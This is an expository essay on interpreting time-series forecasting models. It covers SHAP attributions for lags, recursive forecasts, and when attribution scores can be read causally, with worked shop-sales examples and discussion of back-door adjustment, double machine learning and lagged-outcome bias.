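$$\hat y(t)=10+0.5\,y(t-7)+0.1\sum_{k=1}^{6}y(t-k)-0.2\,m(t).$$

This formula gives the same forecast as the earlier one for every real week. But in the week that began with 170 sales, y(t−7) now scores 35 instead of 28, and the mean scores −2 instead of 5. Past data cannot show which version is better, because both always make the same errors. The choice between them depends on the fitting software, for example on whether it penalises large coefficients. An analyst who explained why last week's average "lowered the forecast" would only be explaining how the software happened to choose between the two formulas.

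### Grouping or withholding lags

A joint score for all the columns computed from last week's sales removes this ambiguity. It is 33 for both versions of the forecaster.

*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a package of the same name for the R programming language. By default, its forecasting function groups each variable's lags and gives the group one score, though users can ask for separate lags. In one example, a model forecasts daily temperature from past temperatures and wind speed, with a reference forecast of 15.3°C. For the next day, past temperatures score −8.90 and wind speed −1.05. For the day after, the scores are −8.59 and −2.11. The wind-speed group includes values for the forecast days themselves, which may be why its score doubles.

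Grouping a variable's lags preserves its history but hides which past day mattered. It can still pair a cold week's temperatures with a heatwave's electricity demand. To avoid such combinations, shapr concentrates on conditional Shapley values, but these can again give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use.

Another option is to build a forecaster that can run with inputs missing. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues did this with SHAPformer, a neural network that forecasts a week of hourly electricity demand. They treated each day of the previous week's demand, and each of the other input series, as a group and hid each group half of the time during training. To calculate v(S), they run the model without the groups outside S, so they don't have to make up replacement values.

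On German grid data, SHAPformer's typical error was 266 megawatts, against 263 for an ordinary network of the same type. Their explanations differed much more: past demand scored highest for SHAPformer, while the hour and the weekday scored high for the ordinary network. Hertel and colleagues reasonably observe that a model can learn the usual daily pattern from either set of inputs. But they explained the ordinary network by replacing inputs with sampled values and SHAPformer by withholding inputs, so some of the difference could come from the explanation method.

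They also argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. The scores do describe what the model does without a day's demand, and the inputs are realistic. But a model trained this way learns to infer the missing day from the remaining ones, so a score measures what the day's information adds, not how the forecast would change if someone overwrote that day's entries and left the others alone.

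Forecasting models no longer always need special training for this. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses two large pretrained models that accept any length of history and any set of drivers. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to two more models and splits the past outcome into four blocks of time.

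Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, keep the lags separate and look for better replacement values. They replace a lag with a prediction from the other lags or with the forecaster's own one-step forecast of it. In one test, they simulated a series in which each value depends on the first and third lags, with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.5, but not on the second. For a standard linear forecaster, the second lag's relevance was close to zero. A neural network also gave the first and third lags the highest relevance. The method measures how much replacing a lag changes the forecasts or their errors over a test period, so a lag that can be predicted almost perfectly from the others will seem irrelevant even if the model relies on it heavily. Cardenas and colleagues warn that a poor forecaster will also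 supply poor replacement values and make the results misleading.

### Forecasts that use earlier forecasts

The meaning of a lag becomes less clear when a forecast is for several steps ahead. A recursive forecaster predicts the next step, then treats that prediction as a recorded value when it predicts the following step. A direct forecaster has a separate function for each horizon (the number of steps ahead) and uses only recorded values of the outcome.

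In both worlds, the original shop forecasters have a coefficient of 0.6 for sales a week earlier. The shop sold 120 units last Friday without a promotion. It plans a promotion for next Friday but not for the Friday after. As before, the forecast for next Friday is 132 in both worlds.

In the second step, the lagged outcome is 132. World A's forecaster predicts 40 + 0.6 × 132 = 119.2. World B's forecaster also subtracts 12 for the promotion a week earlier, so it predicts 107.2. The baseline is again 100 units with no promotions.

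An explanation of the second forecast can treat the 132 as an ordinary input or trace it back to the sales and promotion that produced it.

| Input to the second forecast | World A: stop | World A: trace back | World B: stop | World B: trace back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for next Friday (132) | 19.2 | – | 19.2 | – |
| Last Friday's sales (120) | – | 7.2 | – | 7.2 |
| Next Friday's promotion | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
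| Total | 19.2 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Last Friday's sales contribute 0.6 × 0.6 × 20 = 7.2, because the 0.6 coefficient applies twice. The promotion raises the first forecast by 20, which adds 12 to the second. In World B, the promotion's coefficient of −12 cancels this increase. An explanation that treats the first forecast as an input shows next Friday's promotion lowering the following forecast by 12 units, but deleting the promotion from the plan and rerunning both steps would leave that forecast unchanged.

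Both explanations describe the program accurately, but a planner who wants to know how the plan affects the forecast needs the traced version. Jullum and colleagues use this version in shapr to explain a three-day temperature forecast that uses the two previous temperatures at each step. By the third day, both of those temperatures are forecasts, but they still assign the scores to the last two recorded temperatures. From one starting date, the recorded temperatures have scores of −5.98 and −4.67 for the first day's forecast, and −5.28 and −4.10 for the third day's.

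A direct forecaster has no intermediate forecast to trace, but its scores can differ from a recursive forecaster's. In World A, a direct two-week forecaster fitted to plenty of data gives last Friday's sales a coefficient of 0.36, so those sales again score 7.2. In World B, if demand two weeks apart has a correlation of 0.75², or about 0.56, the direct coefficient is 0.45 and the score is 9. The recursive forecaster does not match this because its first forecast loses some of the information about demand in last Friday's sales.

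### A score for each lag and horizon

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate Shapley value for every combination of input, lag and horizon. It treats each input at each lag as a player and replaces omitted values with the input's training average. The payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast at a given horizon. A positive score means including the value made the forecast more accurate, not that it made the forecast higher. The calculation requires the actual outcome, so it can explain a forecast's error only once that outcome is known.

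TempShap was tested on simulated data with eight inputs, 24 lags and planted signals. One input affected the outcome only at positions 8 to 11 in the window, counting from the oldest value as 0, and another only at positions 16 to 19. TempShap put the centres of importance at 9.7 and 17.0, compared with true centres of 9.5 and 17.5. In another test, the signal shrank by 15% with each step into the future, and the scores showed the same decline.

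These are good results for an easy version of the problem. The simulated inputs are independent from one time step to the next, so each signal has only one possible location. In real series, neighbouring lags share information, so a signal may not have a single location.

Zhao and colleagues tested redundancy between inputs using two noisy copies of the same signal. At a correlation of 0.98, TempShap credited the pair with an average of 104% of the accuracy lost when both were removed together. Removing one value at a time credited them with only about 50%, because each copy could substitute for the other. When the researchers treated each input's entire history as one player, the pair received 347%. They attribute this partly to the unrealistic inputs that such large removals create. This result is a reason not to assume that grouping always helps.

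They also tested, on real weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data, whether removing the highest-scoring values first quickly made the forecasts worse. When they replaced removed values with averages, TempShap's ranking did better than the ranking from one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs. When they used replacements that fitted the remaining values, it did better in only 11. The ranking's apparent quality therefore depended heavily on how the test handled off-support inputs.

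### Scores in a system with known equations

In most applications, nobody knows how the real system would respond to a change in one variable. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* by studying the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. The system is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of their variance on test data.

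The three variables move together, so setting one to its average and leaving the others unchanged usually creates a state that the system never reaches. The equations still apply to that state, so it has a definite future, unlike an input whose seven-day mean doesn't match its daily values. Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate how the true future state responds to changes in the present one. They then built a matching reference for each of three families of methods: plain gradients; gradient times input and related methods; and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

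In both attribution families, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the family's own reference, except for one variant that discards negative contributions. They correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference. A gradient-times-input score and a Shapley value can therefore differ greatly even when both correctly describe the system's response, because they measure different aspects of it.

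This evidence supports reading scores as real responses, but it comes from nearly ideal conditions. The network receives every variable that affects the future, the training data contain no noise, and the system has only three variables. The network also makes each forecast in a single step, so the test leaves out recursive forecasts, where Higgs and colleagues expect feedback to spread errors into the explanations. They consider it established that marginal Shapley values use unrealistic inputs in systems like this, but say nobody has yet measured how much this distorts scores in realistic Earth system models.

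Even here, accurate forecasts did not guarantee accurate explanations. Attribution scores agreed least with their references in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can get the response to each variable wrong and still predict the next state well.

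## When does an effect on the forecast match an effect on the outcome?

In both of the shop's possible worlds, changing today's promotion entry from 0 to 1 raises the forecast by 20 units, and running the promotion raises sales by 20 units. The two effects match for three reasons. The shop picks its promotion days at random, which rules out confounding. The other inputs date from a week earlier, so today's promotion can't affect them. And the forecaster has learned the true average sales for each combination of inputs, from many days both with and without a promotion.

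Most shops don't choose promotion days at random, and the match can then fail even when the forecasts are excellent.

### One formula for the model and the shop

Suppose instead that roadworks block the street on half of all days, and that the manager uses promotions mainly to rescue those days. Average sales are:

| | No promotion | Promotion | Share of days with a promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street open | 100 | 120 | 20% |
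| Roadworks | 60 | 80 | 80% |

The promotion adds 20 units in either row. But sales average only 88 units on promotion days and 92 on other days, because most promotion days have roadworks. A forecaster whose only input is the promotion entry will learn these two averages, so switching the promotion on will lower its forecast by 4 units. This is the best forecast available from one input, but it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to run a promotion.

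A forecasting model that also has a roadworks flag can learn all four averages. To get the effect of the promotion, we weight the two rows by how often each occurs overall. Sales would average 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 100 if the shop always ran a promotion and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 if it never did, so the effect is 20.

This calculation is Pearl's back-door adjustment. For an input X and the other inputs C, the formula is

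$$E[Y\mid do(X=x)]=\int E[Y\mid X=x,\,C=c]\,dP(c).$$

A partial-dependence plot, a common way to draw what a model does, uses a very similar formula. It shows the average output when someone overwrites one input with x in every row of the data and leaves the other entries alone:

$$PD(x)=\int f(x,c)\,dP(c).$$

Zhao and Hastie (2019) pointed out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the two right-hand sides are identical if f(x, c) equals E[Y | X = x, C = c]. A forecasting model that minimises squared error approximates this conditional mean. So a calculation that uses only the spreadsheet can estimate an effect on real sales if the back-door formula applies to the inputs in question.

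The result also applies to some attribution scores, because marginal Shapley values use partial dependence as v(S). If a model has no interactions, an input's marginal score is its partial dependence at the current value minus the average forecast, so the score can be read causally whenever the partial dependence plot can. If there are interactions, the score combines partial dependences for many groups of inputs. The back-door formula then has to hold for every group, which is a much stronger requirement because it rules out any input affecting another.

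The formula always holds for the model's own output. Zhao (2024) points out in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* that applying it to sales requires assuming there is no hidden confounding. That assumption has to be defended, because sales depend on many things the data doesn't record.

### Which other inputs help, and which do harm

The back-door formula applies if the other inputs meet two conditions, which Zhao and Hastie take from Pearl. First, none of them may be a direct or indirect effect of X. Second, they must block every back-door path, which is a route through the causal graph that starts with an arrow into X and creates a correlation between X and the outcome. In the example, the path runs from the promotion back to the roadworks and on to sales, and including the roadworks flag blocks it. A model of how temperature affects electricity demand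 would need the hour of day for the same reason.

Mediators violate the second condition. If the model has an input for visitor numbers, changing only the promotion input leaves out the visitors that the promotion would have attracted. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial-dependence plots show natural direct effects, which are effects on the output when the other inputs keep the values they would have had without the change.

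A common consequence can distort attributions more than a mediator can. In this example, promotions are again random, but now run on half of all days, and there are no roadworks. The shop sells 100 units on a plain day, a promotion adds 20, and a local event adds 30. Events also happen on half of all days, independently of promotions, but the data doesn't include them. The manager hears about events and puts on extra staff whenever there is an event or a promotion. The extra staff have no effect on sales.

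Days with extra staff but no promotion must all have an event, so they average 130. Only half the days with both extra staff and a promotion have an event, so they average 135. On days with extra staff, switching the promotion on will therefore raise the forecast of a model with a staffing input by only 5, although the real effect is 20. If events added 50 units instead of 30, the forecast would fall by 5. Yet adding the staffing input makes the forecasts more accurate, because it carries information about events. Statisticians call a variable like staffing a collider. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) warns that colliders can produce spurious importance even in problems with just two features.

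The back-door formula also needs data for every combination it averages over. If the manager ran promotions on all roadworks days and no others, two cells of the first table would be empty, and more data from the same policy could not separate the effect of the promotion from that of the roadworks. The forecaster would still extrapolate a number for the empty cells. Similarly, a shop that has never cut prices by more than 20% can't learn the effect of a 40% cut from its forecaster without assuming that the pattern continues.

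Zhao and Hastie tried the approach on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. To read the plots causally, they assumed that air pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs, such as crime rates and distance from the centre, block all the back-door paths. House prices hardly changed until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then fell. Adjusting for other inputs can reverse a relationship. In the raw data, prices rise with distance from the centre, but they fall with distance once the model holds the other inputs fixed. Zhao and Hastie call their causal assumptions a "subjective judgment". They leave open whether the drop at 0.67 is causal, and say that such plots should suggest hypotheses for a more careful study, not replace an experiment.

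### One model rarely serves all its inputs

A set of inputs that is right for one causal question is usually wrong for another. This problem is familiar in epidemiology, where papers often present every coefficient from one regression in a single table, typically the second. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all those coefficients as the same kind of effect.

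Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the chance of infection, and all three affect strokes. The regression includes all three, which is the right choice for estimating the effect of HIV. The coefficients then mean different things:

| Coefficient | All causes measured | A hidden factor affects smoking and strokes |
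|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Direct effect, with HIV held fixed | Confounded by the hidden factor |
| Age | Direct effect, with smoking and HIV held fixed | Biased, because smoking is a collider |

With the hidden factor, the regression must include smoking to get the effect of HIV right, but including smoking makes the coefficient on age wrong. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) explains that better data preparation doesn't solve this, because a single model applies the same controls to all its variables. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial for the causal-graph program DAGitty, concludes that usually at most one coefficient in a regression can be read as a total effect. Estimating more than one total effect therefore usually requires separate regressions.

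There are exceptions, though *Reflection on modern methods* calls the circumstances "extremely restrictive". A shop could read the effects of its prices, promotions and window displays from one model if it randomised each separately and none of them affected the others, but few forecasting datasets meet these conditions.

Like Table 2, a chart of attribution scores gives one number for every input of one model. It may well be more misleading, because an epidemiologist at least chose the controls to estimate one effect, whereas a forecaster chose the inputs to reduce error. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo defend tables of many coefficients for exploring a new subject, as in the first months of COVID-19, if researchers describe the coefficients as associations. Charts of attribution scores are defensible for the same use and under the same condition.

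A forecasting model can sometimes be used to answer a less ambitious question, whether an input has any direct effect on the outcome. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider the average change in a model's prediction when an input goes from 0 to 1, which is the difference between two points on its partial-dependence plot. They prove that this change is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome. They assume that there are no unobserved variables, that no input is a consequence of the outcome, that the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, and that the data contain no independences that the causal graph doesn't imply, such as one created when two effects cancel.

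This theorem is useful because it doesn't require knowing how the inputs affect one another. One of its assumptions holds automatically in forecasting, since inputs recorded before the outcome can't be consequences of it. The assumption about unobserved variables is harder to satisfy. When Cheng and colleagues relax it, a nonzero response may come from an input that only stands in for a hidden cause, and sometimes from one that neither causes the outcome nor stands in for a hidden cause.

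### Five inputs with known effects

The renewal simulation by Dillon and colleagues is a good test of these conditions. They trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, on eight inputs for each of 10,000 simulated customers. Then they plotted the model's SHAP scores against the inputs' real effects on subscription renewal.

| Input | Real effect on renewal | Effect suggested by the scores | Source of the error |
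|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, about right | – |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, too small | Interactions with the customer are a mediator |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Overlaps with usage and recent upgrades |
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Hidden need for the product |
| Bug reports | None | Positive | Hidden need for the product |

The attribution for the economy matches its causal effect because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else that affects renewal. Discounts get the wrong sign for the same reason as the promotions on roadworks days. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers are less likely to renew with or without a discount. A manager who chose what to change from the three inputs with the highest overall importance would have picked ad spend and bug reports, which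 have no effect on renewal, and discounts, whose effect has the opposite sign to its attribution.

Ad spend is the most instructive failure because no hidden confounder is involved. In the simulation, ad spend depends only on monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade and random variation, and the model has both of those inputs. They block the back-door paths, so a model that had learned the true conditional mean would not respond to ad spend. This model does, which Dillon and colleagues attribute to regularisation, the preference for simpler models that most fitting procedures build in to avoid fitting noise. Ad spend summarises usage and upgrades in one number, so the model uses it in place of the real causes. The forecasts are almost as accurate, and the result doesn't look odd because most people expect advertising to work.

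### Double machine learning

Choosing one input and estimating its effect separately avoids some of these errors. Double machine learning is a popular way to do this with flexible models. The analyst trains one model to predict the input from the possible confounders and another to predict the outcome from the same confounders. The analyst then subtracts each model's predictions from the actual values and regresses the outcome residuals on the input residuals. The slope of this regression is the estimated effect.

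The roadworks example shows why this works. The only confounder is the roadworks flag. It predicts a promotion probability of 0.2 and average sales of 104 when the street is open, and a promotion probability of 0.8 and average sales of 76 during roadworks.

| Kind of day | Promotion minus prediction | Sales minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Street open, promotion | 0.8 | 16 |
| Street open, no promotion | −0.2 | −4 |
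| Roadworks, promotion | 0.2 | 4 |
| Roadworks, no promotion | −0.8 | −16 |

In every row, the sales remainder is 20 times the promotion remainder, so the slope is 20. The promotion remainder is the part of the promotion that the roadworks don't explain, and it is as good as random if there are no other confounders.

Dillon and colleagues applied the method to ad spend, with the other seven inputs as controls, and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This is consistent with the true effect, which is known to be zero, although a high p-value alone would not normally prove that. When they applied the method to discounts, the estimated effect was still large and negative, because subtracting predictions based on the recorded inputs can't remove bias from an unrecorded confounder. For such cases, they recommend experiments or methods that use partial randomness, such as emailing a random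 group of customers to encourage them to try a feature.

Double machine learning also leaves the choice of controls to the analyst. If the controls include a mediator, the method estimates only a direct effect. Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for a doubtful variable is generally safer than leaving it out, since unnecessary controls tend to hide or split real effects, while omitted ones tend to create false effects. This advice is reasonable for mediators but not for colliders. In the staffing example with the larger events, controlling for staff turns a gain of 20 units into an apparent loss of 5.

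In one study of real sales data, adding controls reversed the sign of an estimated effect. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (Gupta and Surendran, 2025) estimates how unresponsive sellers affect sales, using data on product lines from 2019 to 2024 at Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain. With customers' negative perceptions as the only control, double machine learning suggested that unresponsive sellers *increase* sales. The slope became negative, as Gupta and Surendran had expected, when they added controls for underperforming products and items out of stock.

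They describe this as getting the correct sign, and they are probably right that leaving messages unanswered is bad for business. But no experiment measured the true effect, so we know only that the sign matches what they expected. Both estimates came from double machine learning, so the extra controls changed the sign, rather than the method alone. Some of those controls could be mediators. A seller who doesn't answer messages may well let items run out of stock and annoy customers, in which case the final estimate leaves out part of the harm. A researcher who keeps adding controls until the sign looks right can end up with the wrong controls.

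### Accurate models that disagree

Many researchers skip these steps and read the scores directly. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies and found that about 42.5% treated explanations of a model as facts about the data. In leading journals, 16.1% did.

One study simulated 81 datasets and compared the explanations with the true relationships, checking the ranking of the inputs and the direction of their effects. The models had access to every cause of the outcome, so hidden confounders could not have caused any errors. The explanations matched the truth well on average, but in the worst cases alignment fell to about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Someone with a single real dataset has no direct way to know whether it is one of the bad cases.

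Ragodos and colleagues found that an accurate model is necessary for good alignment but doesn't guarantee it, and that correlation between inputs is the main source of error. A short calculation shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose that the outcome is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, and that x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. Both inputs have a variance of 1. The best model gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 and ignores x₂. A model that gives each a coefficient of 0.5 has a mean squared error of

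$$1+0.5^2\times 2(1-0.95)=1.025,$$

which is only 2.5% higher. With a limited test set, nobody could reliably tell the two models apart by their accuracy, yet one of them gives half the credit to an input that does nothing. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the error would rise by 50%, and the mistake would be obvious. Forecasters should expect to be closer to the first case, since neighbouring lags often have correlations this high.

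The disagreements in the simulations were sometimes large. One model ranked an input first out of 20, while another model with equal accuracy ranked it eleventh. At least one of those rankings must be wrong about the data, even if both are correct about their models.

Ragodos and colleagues offer a useful check for this problem, which is to train several accurate models and compare their explanations. In their simulations, agreement among the models was a strong sign that the importance rankings were correct, but only a weak sign that the directions were. It is less clear whether averaging several models' explanations also helps, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about its benefit for the direction of SHAP scores.

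A shop with several candidate forecasters could run this check in an afternoon. If the scores disagree, that is a good reason not to read any of them causally. Agreement is weaker evidence outside simulations, because models trained on the same columns are missing the same confounders. Gupta and Surendran trained three kinds of tree-based model on the Lowe's data, and the SHAP plots looked broadly alike in all three, including some implausible patterns, such as sales contributions that at first rose with the number of underperforming products. Likewise, if the roadworks flag were missing from the shop's data, every accurate forecaster would lower its forecast by 4 units for a promotion that adds 20.

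## What does a high score for last week's value mean?

Past values of the outcome often get the highest scores of any input. In *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP*, Shukla (2025) trained a boosted-tree model on a classic dataset of monthly airline passenger totals from 1949 to 1960. The inputs were the previous twelve totals, their average and spread, and the month of the year. The total from twelve months earlier had the highest average SHAP score, followed by the previous month's total. Shukla concludes that "yearly seasonality and short-term persistence drive predictions".

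As a statement about predictions, this is correct. As a statement about air travel it would be mostly wrong, since few people fly in July because many others flew the July before. They fly because they have time off, as people did a year earlier. Shukla notes that the scores mirror the correlations between months, but they would do so whether or not past passengers cause later ones. (The paper's exact figures need some caution, because the text gives a monthly maximum of about 622,000 passengers and a table gives 243,000.)

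### Why last week predicts this week

Past outcomes sometimes cause later ones. Customers who try a shop's bread may form a habit of buying it, and people who catch flu this week infect others next week. High sales can also reduce later sales, as when households stock up on washing powder and need no more for a month. World A is an example of past outcomes causing later ones, because last week's buyers bring in their neighbours.

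A past value can also stand in for a lasting condition that the data don't include. If a large office has opened next to the shop, it raises both last Friday's sales and this Friday's, but last Friday's sales don't cause this Friday's. In World B, the lasting condition is local demand.

Past sales also contain the effects of earlier drivers. Substituting World A's equation into itself again and again gives

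$$y(t)=100+20\,[\,p(t)+0.6\,p(t-7)+0.36\,p(t-14)+\dots]+\text{present and past noise}.$$

Last week's sales reflect the remaining effects of old promotions, along with past noise, so a forecasting model that receives this lagged value doesn't need the list of old promotions. Without it, the attribution would go directly to those promotions. Beck and Katz (2011), in *Modeling Dynamics in Time-Series-Cross-Section Political Economy Data*, argue that every dynamic model contains a lagged outcome, explicitly or implicitly, and that there is "nothing pernicious" in using one. I find this a convincing defence of including the lag, but it also means that the lag's score depends partly on which other columns the analyst included.

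### Where World B's 0.6 comes from

In World A, the coefficient of 0.6 is part of the equation that generates sales. World B's equation contains no past sales, so its 0.6 must come from the persistence of demand.

Subtracting the 20 units that a promotion adds leaves demand plus noise, with a variance of 80 + 20 = 100. The noise is unrelated from one week to the next, so only demand connects the two weeks. The covariance is 0.75 × 80 = 60, and the least-squares coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance:

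$$\frac{0.75\cdot 80}{80+20}=0.6.$$

On average, 80% of any departure from usual sales last week reflects unusual demand, and 75% of that unusual demand remains a week later. If the shop sold 120 units last week without a promotion, the best guess is that demand was 116 and will be 112 this week.

In the running example, last week's promotion lifted sales from 100 to 120, and last week's sales score +12 in both worlds. Suppose the shop had run the same promotion but closed early and sold only 100 units. In World A, fewer buyers would have told their neighbours, and today's sales would be 12 units lower. In World B, demand would be the same, so today's sales wouldn't change.

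The forecast would fall by 12 in both worlds. That drop is correct in World A, but in World B it makes the forecast 12 units too low, because the model responds to an early closing as if demand had been weak. On an ordinary promotion day, World B's forecast avoids this error only because last week's promotion has a score of −12, which cancels the lag's score. The same error occurs if the shop ran out of stock last Friday.

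We can't tell which world the shop is in from the strength of the correlation. Leaving promotions aside, sales a week apart have a correlation of 0.6 in both. *Identifying Elasticities in Autocorrelated Time Series Using Causal Mechanism Graphs* (2024) illustrates the same problem with simulations of how demand responds to price. The estimated response had a 50% error in one simulated market where successive values of demand had a correlation of about 0.2, but in another market there could be no error even with a correlation as high as 0.9.

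### True and spurious state dependence

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) names these two kinds of persistence. People who have experienced an event, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. Heckman calls this true state dependence if the experience itself changes their later chances, and spurious state dependence if people only differ in some lasting, unmeasured way.

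The distinction matters for policy. A short-term jobs programme has lasting benefits if unemployment itself damages a person's later prospects, for instance through lost work experience, but the benefits end with the programme if some people are simply more prone to unemployment. A shop that hopes a promotion will win repeat business faces the same uncertainty.

Heckman explains the possibilities by imagining people who each draw repeatedly from their own urn, putting each ball back before the next draw. Drawing a red ball means experiencing the event.

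| Urns | Do past draws help predict later ones? | Do past draws affect later ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with fixed contents | No | No |
| Different for each person, with fixed contents | Yes | No |
| Identical at first; each red draw adds red balls | Yes | Yes |
| Identical at first; random swaps after every draw, whatever its colour | Yes, but less as time passes | No |

World A is like the urns that gain red balls, and World B is like the urns with random swaps, because demand in World B drifts regardless of what the shop sells.

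Shops can differ from one another just as the urns differ from person to person, and this affects forecasters trained on many shops at once. Suppose half of a chain's shops average 80 sales a day and half average 120. Around those averages, sales vary independently from week to week with a variance of 100. The difference between the two groups adds a variance of 400, so a linear forecaster with no column identifying the shop gives last week's sales a coefficient of 400/500 = 0.8. Yet extra sales in one week have no effect on the next in any of the shops. Last week's sales only help to identify the shop, and their coefficient would drop to zero if the model had a column for the shop's identity.

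Heckman discusses the equivalent remedy for people, which is a separate intercept for each person. This requires records of the same people over time, and it removes permanent differences between them but not differences that drift. In Heckman's study of married women's employment, the unmeasured differences faded over time, so separate intercepts would not have removed them completely. After Heckman allowed for this, past employment still had an important effect for women past their childbearing years, but only a weak one for younger women. Methods that handled the differences improperly "dramatically overstate" the effect of past employment. This is decent evidence that the same data can contain both kinds of dependence.

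### Can a lagged outcome hide other effects?

Heckman also showed that exaggerating the effect of past work makes other influences look weaker. If having children reduces employment, a mother's work history already reflects part of that reduction, so a regression that gives the history too much weight underestimates the effect of children.

In 2000, the political scientist Christopher Achen similarly argued that lagged outcomes in general can suppress the explanatory power of other variables. This happens when a driver and the unmeasured influences on the outcome both persist over time. His argument started a long dispute in political science.

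A change to the shop example shows how. The shop now runs promotions on half of all days, but in streaks, so that each day has a 90% chance of matching the same day a week earlier. The streaks are unrelated to demand. A promotion still adds 20 units to the day's sales in both worlds, but a linear forecaster's coefficient for it depends on the other inputs:

| Inputs | World A: coefficient of today's promotion | World B: coefficient of today's promotion |
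|---|---|---|
| Today's promotion only | 38.5 | 20 |
| Today's promotion and last week's sales | 20 | 12.9 |
| Today's promotion, last week's sales and last week's promotion | 20 | 20 |

In World B, adding last week's sales reduces the promotion's coefficient from 20 to 12.9. The forecaster needs last week's sales to estimate demand, but a promotion may have inflated them. If there is a promotion today, there was probably one last week too, so the fitted model offsets the inflated sales by lowering the coefficient of today's promotion. In World A, adding last week's sales corrects a large error, because without them the coefficient of today's promotion includes the lingering effects of earlier ones.

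So it would be a mistake to ban lagged outcomes or to add them without thought. In *Dynamic Models for Dynamic Theories*, Keele and Kelly (2006) simulated a wide range of cases to examine the worry that a lagged outcome biases other coefficients downward when the part of the outcome that the model can't explain is still correlated over time. They found lagged outcomes inappropriate in some circumstances but suitable for many of the theories that political scientists test.

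Wilkins (2017), in *To Lag or Not to Lag?*, replied to the critics that the cure is more lags, of both the outcome and the drivers. Some algebra shows why. Suppose that x is a driver and u collects the unmeasured influences:

$$y(t)=\alpha y(t-1)+\beta x(t)+u(t),\qquad u(t)=\varphi u(t-1)+e(t),$$

where e(t) is fresh noise. Eliminating u gives

$$y(t)=(\alpha+\varphi)\,y(t-1)-\alpha\varphi\,y(t-2)+\beta x(t)-\varphi\beta\,x(t-1)+e(t).$$

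A regression with all four inputs therefore recovers β, the driver's effect. Wilkins tested the extra lags in simulations with the same kind of data that critics had used to argue against including lagged outcomes. The extra lags made the drivers' coefficients much more accurate, and wrongly leaving out lagged outcomes could cause severe bias.

This is a good answer to Achen because the extra lags correct the driver's coefficient, but they don't make the lagged outcome's coefficient causal. The coefficient of y(t−1) is α + φ, where α is the true state dependence and φ is the persistence of whatever the model leaves out. If α is zero, past outcomes have no effect, but the coefficient is still φ.

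Some of what this literature calls bias also depends on which effect the analyst wants. *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* (2025) gives a toy example in which an event directly changes an outcome by 1, 1.2 and 0.5 in three successive periods, and part of each period's outcome carries over to the next. If half carries over, a regression without the lagged outcome estimates 1, 1.7 and 1.35. The paper counts the excess over the direct effects as bias, but these estimates are the total effects, which are the right numbers for someone who asks how much the event raised the outcome.

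Extra lags also do little to correct for a permanent hidden trait that affects both the driver and the outcome. Demetrescu, Frondel and colleagues (2025) simulated 300 individuals over six periods, with a true effect of 1, in *Fixed Effects, Lagged Dependent Variables, and Bracketing*. When the hidden trait pushed the driver and the outcome in the same direction, the estimate was 1.20 from a regression without the lag and 1.14 from one with a lag. When it pushed them in opposite directions, both regressions gave 0.80. Comparing each individual only with itself over time gave the correct answer.

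That method failed in a different simulation, which had no hidden trait but let past outcomes influence the driver, as when a manager responds to a bad week with a promotion. It gave estimates of 0.89 or 1.03, while the regression with the lag was correct. Demetrescu and colleagues warn that the sizes of these errors depend on the settings they chose, so only the presence and direction of the errors are very informative.

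### What carries over to machine-learned forecasters

Other inputs are also suppressed in nonlinear models, since flexible forecasters approximate the conditional mean too. In World B, a boosted-tree model with only today's promotion and last week's sales would also understate the promotion's effect, and so would its SHAP scores. Adding last week's promotion would fix this, given enough data. Analysts can still check for missing lags as econometricians do, by testing whether the forecast errors are correlated over time.

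A suppressed coefficient is a wrong answer for a political scientist estimating an effect, but a forecaster wants accuracy, and the model with a coefficient of 12.9 makes the best linear forecast that its two inputs allow. In this example, a forecaster seeking accuracy would probably find the right inputs anyway, since adding last week's promotion cuts the mean squared error by 13%. But regularisation can bring the problem back even when every relevant column is present, as happened with ad spend in Dillon and colleagues' renewal model. A complicated model also has no single number like α + φ to split into its parts, because the effect of last week's sales may vary with the other inputs.

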